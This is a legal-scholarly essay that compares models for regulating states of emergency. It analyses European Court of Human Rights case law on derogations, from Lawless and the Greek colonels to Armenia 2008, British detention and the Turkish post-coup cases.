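Dyzenhaus concedes that the judicial record is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous", and he gives a dismal example from apartheid South Africa. The police were holding Albie Sachs, an opponent of the government, under a law that allowed ninety days' detention for interrogation. The law had no rule about books, and two judges decided that depriving Sachs of books would be punishment. In 1964 the country's highest court overruled them, reasoning that parliament had intended detention to put psychological pressure on people to talk. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision encouraged the security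 forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity.

Britain's record is better evidence for his position, although progress was slow. In 1917 Lord Shaw dissented from a ruling that upheld detention without trial, because Parliament had never expressly authorised it. Parliament did so in 1939, and the debate that followed led to a tighter regulation that required the minister to have "reasonable cause". In 1942 most of the judges in the House of Lords took the minister's word that he had such cause, over Lord Atkin's dissent. After a judgment by the European Court of Human Rights in the 1990s, Britain created a tribunal that could see the secret evidence, with security-cleared lawyers to test the government's case.

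This took eighty years and came too late to help the people detained in the meantime. A drafter who agrees with Dyzenhaus should write the right to challenge detention into the statute rather than hope that judges will eventually interpret the statute to include it.

### The case for a short emergency regime

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman (2004) argued for a special emergency regime in *The Emergency Constitution*. He feared that politicians would add further repressive laws after each terrorist attack. A short emergency would let the government act visibly, calm the public and try to prevent a second attack, without making the restrictions permanent.

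Emergency clauses like France's give the government almost unlimited power because their drafters were thinking of threats to the state's survival. Ackerman argued that this is the wrong model for terrorism, because even an attack that killed hundreds of thousands of people wouldn't put the terrorists in government. The state would survive, so the law should protect the liberties that people will want afterwards.

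His scheme would mainly give the government the power to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires. As he explained in The American Prospect, the president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. Congress would then have to approve it, with larger majorities for later extensions. He also proposed compensation payments and a role for the courts in preventing predictable abuses. Because the American constitution is so hard to amend, he suggested putting much of this in an ordinary statute.

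Ackerman himself raised the main objection, that officials who have emergency powers will be tempted to use them in moderate crises. Bjørnskov and Voigt support this with their finding that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easier. But their finding is also a reason to make declarations difficult. Mexico's constitution has had an emergency clause since 1917, and by 2020 the country had used it only once, in 1942.

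Ackerman replied that the alternative, leaving judges to improvise, works only if crises are rare. Judges tend to be permissive during a crisis and regret it later. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans. By the 1980s, few constitutional lawyers still defended the decision, and Congress compensated the survivors in 1988. If a second crisis had come before opinion changed, courts would have had the permissive ruling as their precedent.

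This reply depends on a prediction that large attacks would recur often. The United States had no other attack on the scale of 11 September in the following two decades, so the argument is stronger for countries with more frequent crises.

### Ordinary law and the COVID-19 dispute

A government that never receives exceptional powers can't keep them after the crisis. In the United States, a Senate committee found in 1974 that nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation were still in force, some from the 1930s. The usual objection, which Gross shares, is that relying on ordinary law is naive or hypocritical because governments take exceptional measures in a grave crisis anyway.

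During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments relied on public health statutes instead of declaring an emergency. By mid-2020, only 14 of the ICCPR's 173 parties had notified a derogation.

Martin Scheinin, an international lawyer, argued in *To Derogate or Not to Derogate?* (2020) that governments should rely on the ordinary limitations in human rights law instead of derogating, so that every new restriction would still have to pass the usual tests. Alan Greene, a constitutional lawyer, argued for derogation in *Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights in Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) because he saw it as a kind of quarantine for exceptional powers. If governments fit a lockdown into ordinary human rights law, courts may have to stretch that law to allow it, and the weaker protection will remain after the pandemic.

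Something like the stretching that Greene feared took place in Britain. Ministers imposed a lockdown under a 1984 public health act that let them restrict where "a person" goes and whom that person meets. Lawyers disagreed about whether this power could cover the whole population. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Romania's 52-day lockdown hadn't deprived a complainant of his liberty. A government with worse motives could also use that ruling.

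Supporters of Scheinin's view can point out that derogation did little to restrain governments. Marking a measure as exceptional only helps if someone then checks it. Estonia, for example, gave notice of its derogation, but its governing coalition still introduced measures unrelated to the virus.

Scheinin seems right about most pandemic measures, such as limits on gatherings, and the Human Rights Committee's preference for limitations over derogation supports him. Greene's argument is stronger for measures that no natural reading of ordinary law would permit, such as confining healthy people to their homes for months.

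Relying on ordinary law also requires statutes that suit the crisis. India entered the pandemic with an epidemics act from 1897 and Ireland with a health act from 1947. Governments with unsuitable laws had to amend them in a hurry, and Denmark allowed twelve hours to review its amendments.

### Breaking the law openly

Gross thinks that governments will do whatever they consider necessary in a grave crisis, and that emergency rules written into law eventually spread into normal times. He therefore proposes to leave the law as it is and expect officials to break it in extreme cases:

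1. An official breaks the law because she believes that the public's safety requires it.
2. She openly admits what she did and explains why.
3. The public, directly or through its representatives, decides whether to ratify her action or punish her.

In Gross's main example, the police hold someone who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall and won't reveal where it is. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute. Interrogators who tortured the suspect would have committed a crime, and could only hope that prosecutors or a jury would spare them, or that they would be pardoned. They couldn't be sure of this in advance, so they would have a strong reason not to break the law unless the stakes were very high. Even if the public forgave them, the suspect might receive compensation.

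A case from 1804 shows how this can work. Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a Danish ship leaving a French port, on orders from President John Adams. Congress had authorised seizures only of ships sailing *to* French ports. The Supreme Court held that the president's order couldn't make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. The limit set by Congress stood, and Congress later reimbursed Little, who had acted in good faith.

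One objection to Gross's model is that it puts no legal limit on what officials may do. He replies that most officials are reluctant to break the law, especially if they will have to justify themselves to a public that might reject their reasons. His reply assumes a public that values its constitution and a legislature that the ruler doesn't control. Voters seemed to ratify Bukele's mass detentions when they re-elected him in a landslide.

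Officials also have little reason to admit breaking the law. Gross notes that since Abraham Lincoln, American presidents have defended emergency measures by claiming a constitutional power to take them, and that the government now almost always pays the damages when courts find federal officials personally liable. An openly illegal measure could hardly be part of a valid derogation either, since a derogating state must follow its own law.

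### Evidence on whether emergency clauses reduce abuse

Bjørnskov and Voigt measure how much power a constitution gives the government in an emergency. Their Index of Emergency Powers has six components:

| Component | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | Legislature or courts | Head of government or cabinet |
| Who must approve it | Legislature or courts | Nobody |
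| Permitted grounds | Only war and natural disasters | Internal security or "general danger" |
| Dissolving parliament | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Suspending rights | None | All |
| Censorship and property | No special powers | Seizure without due compensation |

The index scores each of its six components from 0 to 1 and weights them equally, because no accepted theory ranks them. A total of 0 means the tightest limits and 1 means no effective limits. The first three components measure how easy it is to declare an emergency, and the last three measure what the government gains by declaring one.

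For example, suppose the cabinet declares an emergency (1), the legislature must approve it (0), internal security is a permitted ground (1), and the government can suspend some rights (0.67) but has neither of the other two powers (0 and 0). These six scores average 0.44. Bjørnskov and Voigt give Ghana's 1957 constitution 0.14 and Hungary's 2011 constitution 0.71. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31.

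The index covers only the text of constitutions, so it misses emergency powers in statutes. It also doesn't measure who controls the institutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt grouped 351 constitutions by their features and placed Hungary's in the group they call "strong legislature", but the legislature offered little protection while Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats.

Studies conflict on whether emergency clauses reduce repression. Davenport (1996) found less political repression where a constitution explicitly mentioned martial law or a state of emergency. Keith and Poe (2004) found that, during domestic unrest, there were more violations of physical integrity, such as torture and political killings, where emergency clauses put tighter limits on the executive.

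Both findings could be true, because Davenport studied whether a clause existed, Keith and Poe studied how strict it was, and the two studies measured different harms. Strict limits seem unlikely to cause torture. Countries with a history of state violence may be more likely to adopt strict limits, or governments that can't easily use emergency powers may turn to secret violence instead.

Bjørnskov and Voigt have since used their index to study natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. The power to suspend rights explained most of the difference. Severe disasters in these countries also led to more violations of physical integrity.

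This is poor support for the usual argument that governments need broad powers to save lives. But it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths. If they had, the effect should have been larger when a government declared an emergency and activated them, but it was much the same either way. Governments with broad emergency clauses may instead handle disasters badly for other reasons.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) also report, in the introduction to *State of Emergency*, that countries take longer to return to normal after an emergency when the executive stands to gain more power from it. Together with the disaster results, this suggests that drafters should worry at least as much about the power a government gains from an emergency as about how it declares one.

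### Choosing between the options

Most countries should probably have a narrow emergency regime and also keep their ordinary health, policing and disaster statutes up to date. Good ordinary laws reduce the need for emergency declarations, and a special regime gives judges and legislators definite rules to enforce when those laws aren't enough. Gross's model, in which officials break the law in an emergency and then ask for forgiveness, doesn't need to be written into law because officials can always do that anyway.

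Drafters should be careful about creating several levels of emergency. Estonia and Chile both require parliament's approval for the most serious levels, but during the pandemic both governments declared a lower level that didn't need it. Chile's government then used its pandemic powers to curb protests that had begun before the virus arrived. If a lower level lets the government detain people or ban protests, it should require parliament's approval too.

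## Deciding whether a public emergency exists

The Strasbourg Court defined a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation" in the first case it decided, *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). It took the phrase to mean an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community of which the State is composed". The case concerned Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), whom the Irish government had held for five months in 1957 without bringing him before a judge.

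The Court decided that Ireland had such a crisis. The IRA, a secret army, was operating from Irish territory and using violence. Its raids into Northern Ireland were damaging relations with Britain, and its attacks had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956. In early July it had carried out a deadly ambush near the border, just before an anniversary that was always tense, and the Court considered the danger imminent. The Court conceded that Irish public institutions were still working more or less normally, so a government can meet the test without showing that its institutions have broken down.

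### The four elements

Until the late 1990s, a separate body called the European Commission of Human Rights examined complaints before they could reach the Court. The European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*, a report that a group of its members completed in October 1969, contains a four-part version of the *Lawless* definition, which the full Commission adopted a month later:

1. The emergency is actual or imminent.
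2. Its effects involve the whole nation.
3. It threatens the continuance of the organised life of the community.
4. It is exceptional, in that the restrictions the treaty normally permits for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The word "imminent" comes from the authentic French text of the *Lawless* judgment and is missing from the English text. Under this requirement, a state can't derogate over a danger that might develop in some future year, but the Court has since added that a state needn't wait for disaster to strike before derogating.

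A crisis in one region can satisfy the second element, as the guide by the European Court of Human Rights confirms, citing terrorism in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. The Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drafted in Sicily in 1984 to interpret the ICCPR, require an emergency to affect the whole population, but not necessarily the whole territory. They aren't binding, though lawyers often cite them.

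"Organised life" is the vaguest element, and the Siracusa Principles are more specific about it than the case law. They require a threat to people's physical safety, to the state's independence or territory, or to the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone don't qualify, and neither does internal unrest that falls short of a grave and imminent threat. Under the ICCPR, the Human Rights Committee allows derogation even during armed conflict only if, and to the extent that, the conflict threatens the life of the nation.

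The fourth element is the easiest to check. A reviewer can ask which ordinary powers the government already had, whether it used them, and how they failed. This inquiry resembles the strict necessity test but comes earlier, because the reviewer is deciding whether ordinary restrictions could have dealt with the crisis at all.

### The Greek colonels' claim

Army officers seized power in Athens on 21 April 1967, five weeks before a parliamentary election. They cancelled the election, suspended much of the constitution and notified a derogation, citing internal dangers to public order and the security of the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece. In its defence, the new government pointed to a communist plot, a constitutional crisis and street disorder.

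The Commission's members tested each claim against evidence. The weapons the authorities had found were negligible in number and quality. The main document about the alleged plot provided for force only if the right postponed the election indefinitely or refused to accept losing it. There had been real violence. In one clash, with building workers in Athens, about fifty police officers were injured, but police restored order the same afternoon. Police had also cleared a university occupation in Salonica "in a few minutes", without needing the army. Of the 23 strikes on the government's list, eight had lasted four hours or less and only two more than two days.

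The deposed prime minister and his ministers of defence and public order testified that there had been no emergency. They had a grievance against the colonels, but they were also conservatives with no sympathy for the communists. That April, the public order minister had banned a left-wing march and refused to negotiate with its organisers, who called it off.

The colonels' best argument was that the election would have produced a coalition under communist control, which would then have taken over the state. The Commission's members found that such a coalition wasn't certain or even likely. They also noted that the army had quickly rounded up the communists on the day of the coup, which suggested that the supposed plotters could not act in an organised way in a crisis.

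The full Commission reached the same conclusion about the emergency. The governments of the other member states endorsed its opinion in the Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1* (1970), after Greece had renounced the Convention. The dictatorship lasted until 1974.

### Armenia, March 2008

The Greek claim came from a military government that had just abolished elections. Armenia's claim is a better test because it came from an elected government facing serious violence. The facts are in *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights case brought by the publisher of an opposition newspaper.

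Armenia held a presidential election on 19 February 2008. The ruling party's candidate, Serzh Sargsyan, was declared the winner, and supporters of his main opponent, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, gathered daily in a central square in Yerevan, the capital, to protest against alleged fraud. Tens of thousands came at times, and several hundred camped there. Early on 1 March, police cleared the square. Thousands then gathered near the mayor's office, and fighting broke out in the surrounding streets. Some protesters built barricades, burned vehicles and threw petrol bombs, while police used tear gas, stun grenades and rubber bullets. Ten people died, at least eight of them civilians.

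At about 10.30 that night, President Robert Kocharyan declared a twenty-day state of emergency in Yerevan. His decree banned rallies and strikes and limited media reports on domestic politics to official information. Parliament approved it three hours later, and the disorder ended before morning.

Security officers twice stopped the newspaper from going to print without giving a reason, the second time after the president had relaxed the decree so that it prohibited only "obviously false or destabilising" information and calls to join illegal activities.

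Armenia described an armed and planned uprising to the Council of Europe, and also complained that the protesters had played loud music all night, sung through loudspeakers and danced. The Court compared the main claims with reports from other sources, including Armenia's own ombudsman, and with its findings in earlier cases about the same day.

| Government's claim | Court's finding |
|---|---|
| Organisers planned to arm the protesters for riots | No evidence of a plan to distribute weapons that day |
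| Protesters attacked the police first | No evidence for this, and credible reports that police used excessive force without first ordering the crowd to leave |
| A mob attacked police with guns and grenades | The main crowd stayed peaceful; small groups nearby fought with improvised weapons |
| Ten people died because of the riots | No evidence that protesters caused any of the deaths |

The Court accepted that this was a serious public-order situation but held that the government had failed to "demonstrate convincingly" that the situation threatened the life of the nation. The derogation was therefore invalid, and the Court didn't need to ask whether the measures were strictly necessary. It judged the ban on the newspaper under the ordinary rules on free expression and found a violation.

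A reviewer can go through the four elements separately, though the judges didn't. The danger was certainly actual on the evening of 1 March, but it passed within hours, while the decree ran for almost three more weeks. The worst violence was in a few streets of one city. Parliament was able to meet in the middle of the night, and the government produced nothing to suggest that other institutions were about to stop working. The government also never showed that ordinary police powers, properly used, would have failed. A parliamentary inquiry called the decree the only way out, but it mostly listed the damage and didn't explain why a ban on opposition newspapers would help.

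Two features of the judgment matter for later cases. The Court required proof of an emergency even though the newspaper's publisher hadn't explicitly disputed that there was one. It also admitted that it had too little material to work out how the violence had escalated, and it counted this gap against the government.

Strasbourg Observers (2021), a legal blog, reads the judgment as resting partly on the government's active role in the escalation, but the Court found only that the police operation "may have played a role". Provocation should not automatically rule out a public emergency, since people may need protection from a grave crisis even if their government caused it. But it is a good reason to distrust the government's description of the crisis.

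The Court ruled thirteen years after the ban and awarded the company €9,000. By then, the newspaper's former editor, Nikol Pashinyan, was prime minister, Armradio noted.

### Official proclamation

The ICCPR requires a state to proclaim an emergency officially before it derogates. The proclamation gives the emergency a date, an area and a responsible official, and people can then challenge it.

Armenia proclaimed its emergency openly, but on a doubtful legal basis. Its constitution let the president declare an emergency and required a separate statute to set out the rules, which parliament had never passed. Until it did, a transitional clause authorised the president to take whatever measures the situation required, but the clause did not mention declaring an emergency. The Strasbourg Court noted the problem but did not resolve it, because the ban on the newspaper was unlawful anyway. The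 Human Rights Committee would have had more reason to decide the question, because it ties proclamation closely to national law.

The missing statute also left the publisher with no court to hear its challenge. The Administrative Court reasoned that, without a statute, it could compare the decree only with the constitution, which was the Constitutional Court's job. The Constitutional Court held that private parties couldn't challenge a presidential decree. The Strasbourg Court found that this violated the right of access to a court. Anyone drafting an emergency clause should write the statute at the same time and specify in it which court hears challenges to a declaration.

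The government is also bound by the area it declares. Armenia's decree covered only Yerevan, but the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner found that the authorities had also restricted rallies in other major cities. In *Case of Barseghyan v. Armenia* (2021), which the European Court of Human Rights decided on the same day as the newspaper case, the government couldn't rely on the derogation for an arrest in another city. A local court there had used the situation in Yerevan to justify a blanket ban on assembly.

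### Britain after 11 September 2001

Britain derogated in late 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain, and no other European state derogated over the same threat. In the *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the detainees argued that the Court had never accepted as a public emergency a vague fear of an attack that nobody had declared imminent. The Court's earlier terrorism cases concerned campaigns already under way. The detainees also objected that the threat might have been to Britain's allies rather than to Britain.

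The House of Lords had already considered the question in December 2004. Eight of the nine judges left the finding of an emergency standing, though most of them rejected the detention power because it applied only to foreigners. Lord Hoffmann dissented on the emergency, writing that the real threat to the life of the nation "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He accepted that terrorists might be planning to kill many people in Britain, but he thought that a nation's life consists of its institutions and values, which had survived much worse.

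The Strasbourg Court sided with the majority in 2009. It pointed out that it had previously accepted emergencies in which state institutions weren't in the kind of danger Lord Hoffmann required. *Lawless* is an example.

Lord Hoffmann's reading fits the words of the treaty better, and it resembles Ackerman's point that terrorists can't take over a government by bombing a city. But it would leave a state unable to derogate before an attack that might kill thousands if parliament and the courts were likely to survive. The Court's reading avoids this problem, but under it the threshold test excludes few crises. The strict necessity test, rather than the threshold test, protected the detainees in Britain.

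### Why the Court defers to governments

The margin of appreciation began in the 1950s, when the Commission examined British emergency measures in Cyprus and allowed the government some discretion in judging the threat. The Court now calls the margin "wide" in emergencies, mainly because national authorities are closer to events. In *Individual Opinion of Mr. G. Maridakis*, a separate opinion in *Lawless*, Judge Maridakis (1961) gives a blunter justification, writing that when a state is fighting for its life, "no one can demand that it refrain from taking special emergency measures".

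This assumes that the state is in such a fight, which is what the Court has to decide. Critics add that governments are most tempted to exaggerate during a crisis, so supervision should become stricter then. Several human rights groups made a version of this argument in *Brannigan and McBride* and asked the Court to narrow the margin the longer an emergency lasts. The Court kept the wide margin. One of the Commission's members in the Greek case had gone further and rejected the doctrine entirely. The Human Rights Committee also rejected the margin of appreciation for free expression in 2011.

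The harm from deference is hard to measure because nobody knows how many accepted emergencies would have failed a stricter test. The Court's guide cites only two rejected claims of emergency, Greece's and Armenia's, more than fifty years apart. Most of the other cases plainly involved a grave crisis, and in several the applicant didn't dispute it.

The best defence of the margin is that judges lack the facts, especially when the evidence is secret. An international court can't easily assess intelligence about a terrorist cell, but a national court can if the law lets it see the material. In *A. and Others*, the special tribunal that handled the detainees' appeals had examined both secret and public evidence, so the Strasbourg judges were deferring to other judges as well as to ministers. In the Armenian case, the Strasbourg judges remarked that no national court had examined the need for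 the emergency.

This approach rewards governments for allowing judicial review, which seems sensible, but it depends on the national court's independence. When the Strasbourg Court accepted Türkiye's emergency in 2018, it relied partly on the Turkish Constitutional Court's view of the coup attempt. That court had declined to review the emergency decrees after police arrested two of its members. The coup attempt was serious enough that the Strasbourg Court would surely have reached the same conclusion anyway, but in a closer case an endorsement from such a court should count for little.

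### Facts that emerge later

A government has to decide before it knows how the crisis will turn out. The Strasbourg Court therefore judges an emergency mainly on the facts known when the state derogated, although it may also consider what emerged afterwards. In *A. and Others*, it cited the London bombings of July 2005 as confirmation that the danger had been real.

Hindsight is less reliable when no attack follows, because the threat may have been imaginary or the emergency measures may have prevented an attack. Later information is most useful when it shows what officials knew, or could have found out, on the day of the declaration. The Greek evidence about weapons was of this kind, since the caches were as small before the coup as after it.

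According to Pan.am's *ECHR* (2025), a news report on *Farmanyan v. Armenia*, the Strasbourg Court held Armenia responsible for violating the right to life of seven of the nine civilians who died in the March 2008 crackdown. It also found that Armenia had never investigated the deaths properly and had failed to cooperate with the Court. The government had used those deaths to justify its emergency. A reviewer should be wary of casualty figures until an independent investigation has established who caused the deaths.

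### Who should prove the emergency

The Commission's members put the burden of proof on the Greek government, while allowing it a margin of appreciation. The Human Rights Committee likewise expects a state to justify its decision to proclaim an emergency. This is the right rule, and the argument that judges lack the facts supports it, because the party with the facts can best produce them. The Greek government had access to every published and secret file in the country, so the Commission's members took its "very slender evidence" as a sign that no better evidence existed.

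A government's opponents also find it hard to disprove its claim of an emergency once emergency rule has begun. Some may be in detention, and in Armenia the newspapers most likely to investigate the official account couldn't publish.

The burden shouldn't be so heavy that only a completed disaster would satisfy it. A government should have to show that its fear was reasonable on the information it had, and it can do this only if it kept a record. A drafter could require it to publish the following with the declaration, or within a few days if the crisis is too urgent:

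| Question | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|
| Is the danger actual or imminent? | Dated incidents, and threat assessments that officials wrote before the declaration |
| Whom does it affect? | The area of the emergency, with a reason for including each part |
| What does it threaten? | The services or institutions that have stopped working, or that officials expect to stop, and why |
| Why are ordinary powers inadequate? | The powers the authorities have already used, and how they fell short |
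| Does anyone in government disagree? | Contrary assessments from police, ministers, health officials or the ombudsman |
| Is there secret evidence? | A summary of what it concerns, and the name of the court that has seen it |

Governments will object most to publishing contrary assessments, since officials may stop writing candid advice if they expect it to become public. Giving those assessments to the reviewing court immediately and to the public later would partly address this objection. Such assessments were decisive, or nearly so, in the Greek case, because the ministers responsible for order and defence at the time of the colonels' coup had seen no emergency.

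## Limiting what may be done in an emergency

In a real emergency, the strict necessity requirement and the lists of non-derogable rights limit what a government may do. The requirement matters more for preventing entrenchment, because the lists omit most of the rights a ruler would want to suspend to stay in power.

### Four questions about each measure

The guide to Article 15 by the European Court of Human Rights lists more than a dozen considerations from the case law. Most of them fit under four questions:

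1. Would ordinary law have been enough?
2. Does the measure answer the threat in the declaration?
3. How far does it reach, in place and in time?
4. What checks surround it?

*Lawless*, the Irish detention case of 1961, illustrates the first and the last. Ireland had special criminal courts, but prosecutors struggled to gather evidence because witnesses were afraid of the IRA and most of its attacks took place across the border. The Court rejected sealing the border as an alternative to detention because it would have hurt the whole population. It also relied on the checks around detention. Parliament could cancel the power by resolution, a commission that included two judges heard detainees' complaints, and the government had promised to release anyone who undertook to obey the law. Lawless himself was released after giving that undertaking.

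The second question rules out measures like Türkiye's emergency decree on winter tyres. It also applies to individuals, since the government must show a sufficient connection between the person's case and the crisis. The guide cites a 2021 judgment that found no such connection in Türkiye's prosecution of a man for insulting the president.

Armenia wasn't the first state to rely on a derogation outside the area it covered. In the 1990s, Türkiye tried to use a derogation for its south-eastern provinces to justify detaining members of parliament in Ankara, and the Court rejected the argument. The Court also applies the test more strictly as a crisis loses intensity, even if the emergency still exists, so a curfew that was lawful in the first week may become unlawful by the sixth month even if its wording hasn't changed.

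The Human Rights Committee points out that because each emergency measure is scrutinized individually, a right never stops applying entirely, even after a state validly derogates from it.

### Seven days or fourteen without a judge

Article 5 of the ECHR requires the authorities to bring a criminal suspect promptly before a judge. In November 1988, the Strasbourg Court ruled in *Brogan and Others* that four days and six hours was too long, even for terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland. Less than a month later, Britain derogated from Article 5 rather than let judges decide on longer detention, and police went on holding suspects for up to seven days on a minister's authority.

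In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the detention of two men whom police had arrested about two weeks after Britain's derogation. Police held one for more than six and a half days and the other for just over four. The men argued that Britain had derogated to escape the *Brogan* judgment, since nothing else had changed in Northern Ireland. This was a good argument, but the Court found that the derogation was a genuine response to terrorism. British governments had considered the detention power necessary since 1974, and had believed they could use it without derogating.

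Britain also had to explain why judges couldn't approve the longer detentions. It said the evidence often came from informants and the police couldn't safely show it to the suspect or his lawyer. It argued that judges who approved detention on secret evidence would look like part of the investigation. The applicants replied that courts in Northern Ireland already handled confidential information in bail hearings. The Court left the choice to the government, noting that the local judiciary was small and vulnerable to attack.

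Three years later, the Turkish government lost *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) at the European Court of Human Rights. Police in south-east Türkiye had arrested Zeki Aksoy, a metalworker, on suspicion of helping the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. They held him for at least fourteen days and tortured him by hanging him from his arms, which temporarily paralysed both arms. The Court accepted that the PKK's violence had created a public emergency in the region, but not that the emergency required holding him for so long.

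| | *Brannigan and McBride* | *Aksoy* |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a judge | Up to seven days | At least fourteen days, under a law that allowed thirty |
| Reason for excluding judges | Secret evidence, and the risk to judges' independence | Difficult investigations over a large area, with no detailed explanation |
| Challenge in court | Habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether a detention is lawful | No realistic possibility |
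| Lawyer | An enforceable right after 48 hours | No access |
| Doctor and family | Access to a doctor, and a right to have a relative or friend told | Neither |
| Result | Derogation accepted, 22 votes to 4 | Violation found, 8 votes to 1 |

According to Law and Pluralism, an Italian university's case database, the Court again accepted seven days' detention in 2001 (*Marshall v. the United Kingdom*) but rejected eleven days in 2003 (*Nuray Sen v. Turkey*). This doesn't mean seven days is always safe, because the British cases depended so much on the safeguards. Seven days without a lawyer or any way to reach a court would probably have failed too. El Salvador's fifteen-day limit is about as long as the detention in *Aksoy*. El Salvador isn't bound by the ECHR, but a reviewer there could ask its government the same questions.

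The safeguards in Northern Ireland may have been weaker than they looked. The applicants and the human rights groups supporting them pointed out that nobody had ever challenged any of the thousands of extension orders in court. Judge De Meyer of the European Court of Human Rights, one of the four dissenters, thought seven days' detention unacceptable even in Northern Ireland. The majority answered that the two applicants could have used habeas corpus but didn't.

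*Aksoy* also shows how suspending one right can endanger another. A state may never torture, but it may derogate from the duty to bring a suspect promptly before a judge. That duty can help prevent torture, because a judge who sees a prisoner on the third day may notice injuries or deter the police from causing them. The prosecutor who saw Aksoy just before his release did not ask about his injured arms.

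### A power that applied only to foreigners

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain faced a real emergency but found that its power to detain foreign terrorism suspects was not strictly necessary. It said that a measure affecting a fundamental right such as liberty must be a genuine response to the emergency, fully justified by its special circumstances and subject to adequate safeguards against abuse.

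The government had chosen an immigration measure for a security problem. The law subjected foreigners to indefinite detention but did not address the threat from British citizens. It also let detainees leave if another country would take them, and two of the eleven applicants did, one for Morocco and one for France. The House of Lords had found it hard to see why the government would let a dangerous terrorist go free across the Channel.

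Britain replied that foreigners were the greater threat and that it was reasonable to deal with them first. It added that detaining British Muslims might have helped extremists to recruit. The Court saw no persuasive evidence for either claim, and noted that the British courts, which had seen the secret material, weren't convinced that foreigners were more dangerous. It found that Britain had violated the rights of the nine applicants who had stayed, most of whom were detained until March 2005.

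A ban on discrimination tends to limit the severity of emergency measures, because governments find it much harder to impose harsh measures on people who vote. A government can comply with the ban by extending detention to everyone, and Britain could have extended its power to its own citizens. Instead, in 2005 it introduced control orders, which restricted suspects' lives outside prison and applied to citizens and foreigners alike. However, the ban offers little protection to an unpopular minority under a neutrally worded law.

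In the same judgment, the Strasbourg Court rejected the British government's argument that its own judges should leave it a wide margin of appreciation. The Court said the margin concerns the relationship between an international court and a state, so national judges don't owe their government the same deference. A drafter can write this into the statute by requiring the national court to decide for itself whether a measure was necessary.

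### The Turkish emergency, one measure at a time

The Strasbourg Court accepted that there was an emergency after the coup attempt of July 2016. It never rejected Türkiye's derogation as a whole, but examined the measures that individuals complained about.

In January 2018, Türkiye's Constitutional Court found no strong evidence against Mehmet Hasan Altan, a journalist and academic who had been in detention for about sixteen months. Prosecutors had accused him of trying to overthrow the constitutional order. They relied on two articles, remarks on television the night before the coup attempt, an account at a bank linked to the Gülen movement and a one-dollar bill with a serial number beginning with F. An Istanbul court refused to release him, claiming that the Constitutional Court had no power to assess the evidence.

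In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that detention without reasonable suspicion could not be strictly required by the emergency. It adopted the reasoning of Türkiye's Constitutional Court that the right to liberty would be meaningless if the state could detain people without strong evidence of an offence. It also found a breach of free expression and wrote that an emergency "must not serve as a pretext for limiting freedom of political debate". The Court's press release *Judgment Sahin Alpay c. Turquie* (2018) reports the same main findings for another journalist, Şahin Alpay. Alpay was still awaiting a verdict, and the Court told Türkiye to end his detention as soon as possible.

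The emergency did help Türkiye on one point. The Constitutional Court took fourteen months to decide Altan's complaint, which would normally be too slow. The Strasbourg Court excused the delay because the complaint raised new questions and more than 100,000 applications had reached the Constitutional Court in the fifteen months after the coup attempt.

Even after these rulings, preventive detention without criminal charges can still be lawful in an emergency, as *Lawless* had accepted. In several later Turkish cases, the judges explained that the detention law required strong suspicion both before and after the emergency was declared. Türkiye hadn't suspended that requirement, so there was no emergency measure for the derogation to cover. A government that passed a law allowing detention on weaker grounds would have to defend it under the strict necessity test, as Britain did.

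*Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* (2019) concerned one of the two Constitutional Court judges police arrested after the coup attempt. A court ordered his detention on 20 July 2016, the day before the emergency took effect. Strasbourg Observers (2019) explains that the Strasbourg Court nevertheless accepted that the derogation met the formal requirements. Even so, the derogation did not justify the detention. Law and Pluralism's *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* reports that authorities may not detain anyone on a "mere suspicion", even in an emergency.

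Turkish law normally protected judges from ordinary detention unless they were caught in the act of committing a crime. The Turkish courts treated suspected membership of a criminal organisation as a crime in progress, so this exception could apply at any time. In *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights held that this reading defeated a protection meant to keep the judiciary independent of the executive. The judgment also records that an emergency decree gave the Constitutional Court power to dismiss its own members for links to terrorist groups.

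In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), a public agency had dismissed Hamit Pişkin under an emergency decree for alleged links to an illegal organisation. The Court was prepared to accept a simplified procedure for dismissing officials who had clearly taken part in the coup attempt. But the Turkish courts had barely examined Pişkin's arguments, although the decree didn't stop them from doing so, and the Court found that the derogation couldn't justify this failure. It added that judges should read an emergency decree as allowing judicial review unless the decree clearly and explicitly excludes it. Drafters can write the same presumption into a national law.

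The most far-reaching case is the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber judgment in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Yalçınkaya, a teacher, was one of about 50,000 civil servants the government dismissed under a single decree. A court then sentenced him to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that Turkish courts considered exclusive to the Gülen movement, although anyone could download it for about two years.

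Turkish law required proof that a member knew of the organisation's criminal aims and shared them. The courts in effect presumed both from use of the app, regardless of the messages' content. The Grand Chamber held by eleven votes to six that this violated Article 7, which forbids punishment without law. The derogation did not affect this finding because states cannot derogate from Article 7, even in an emergency.

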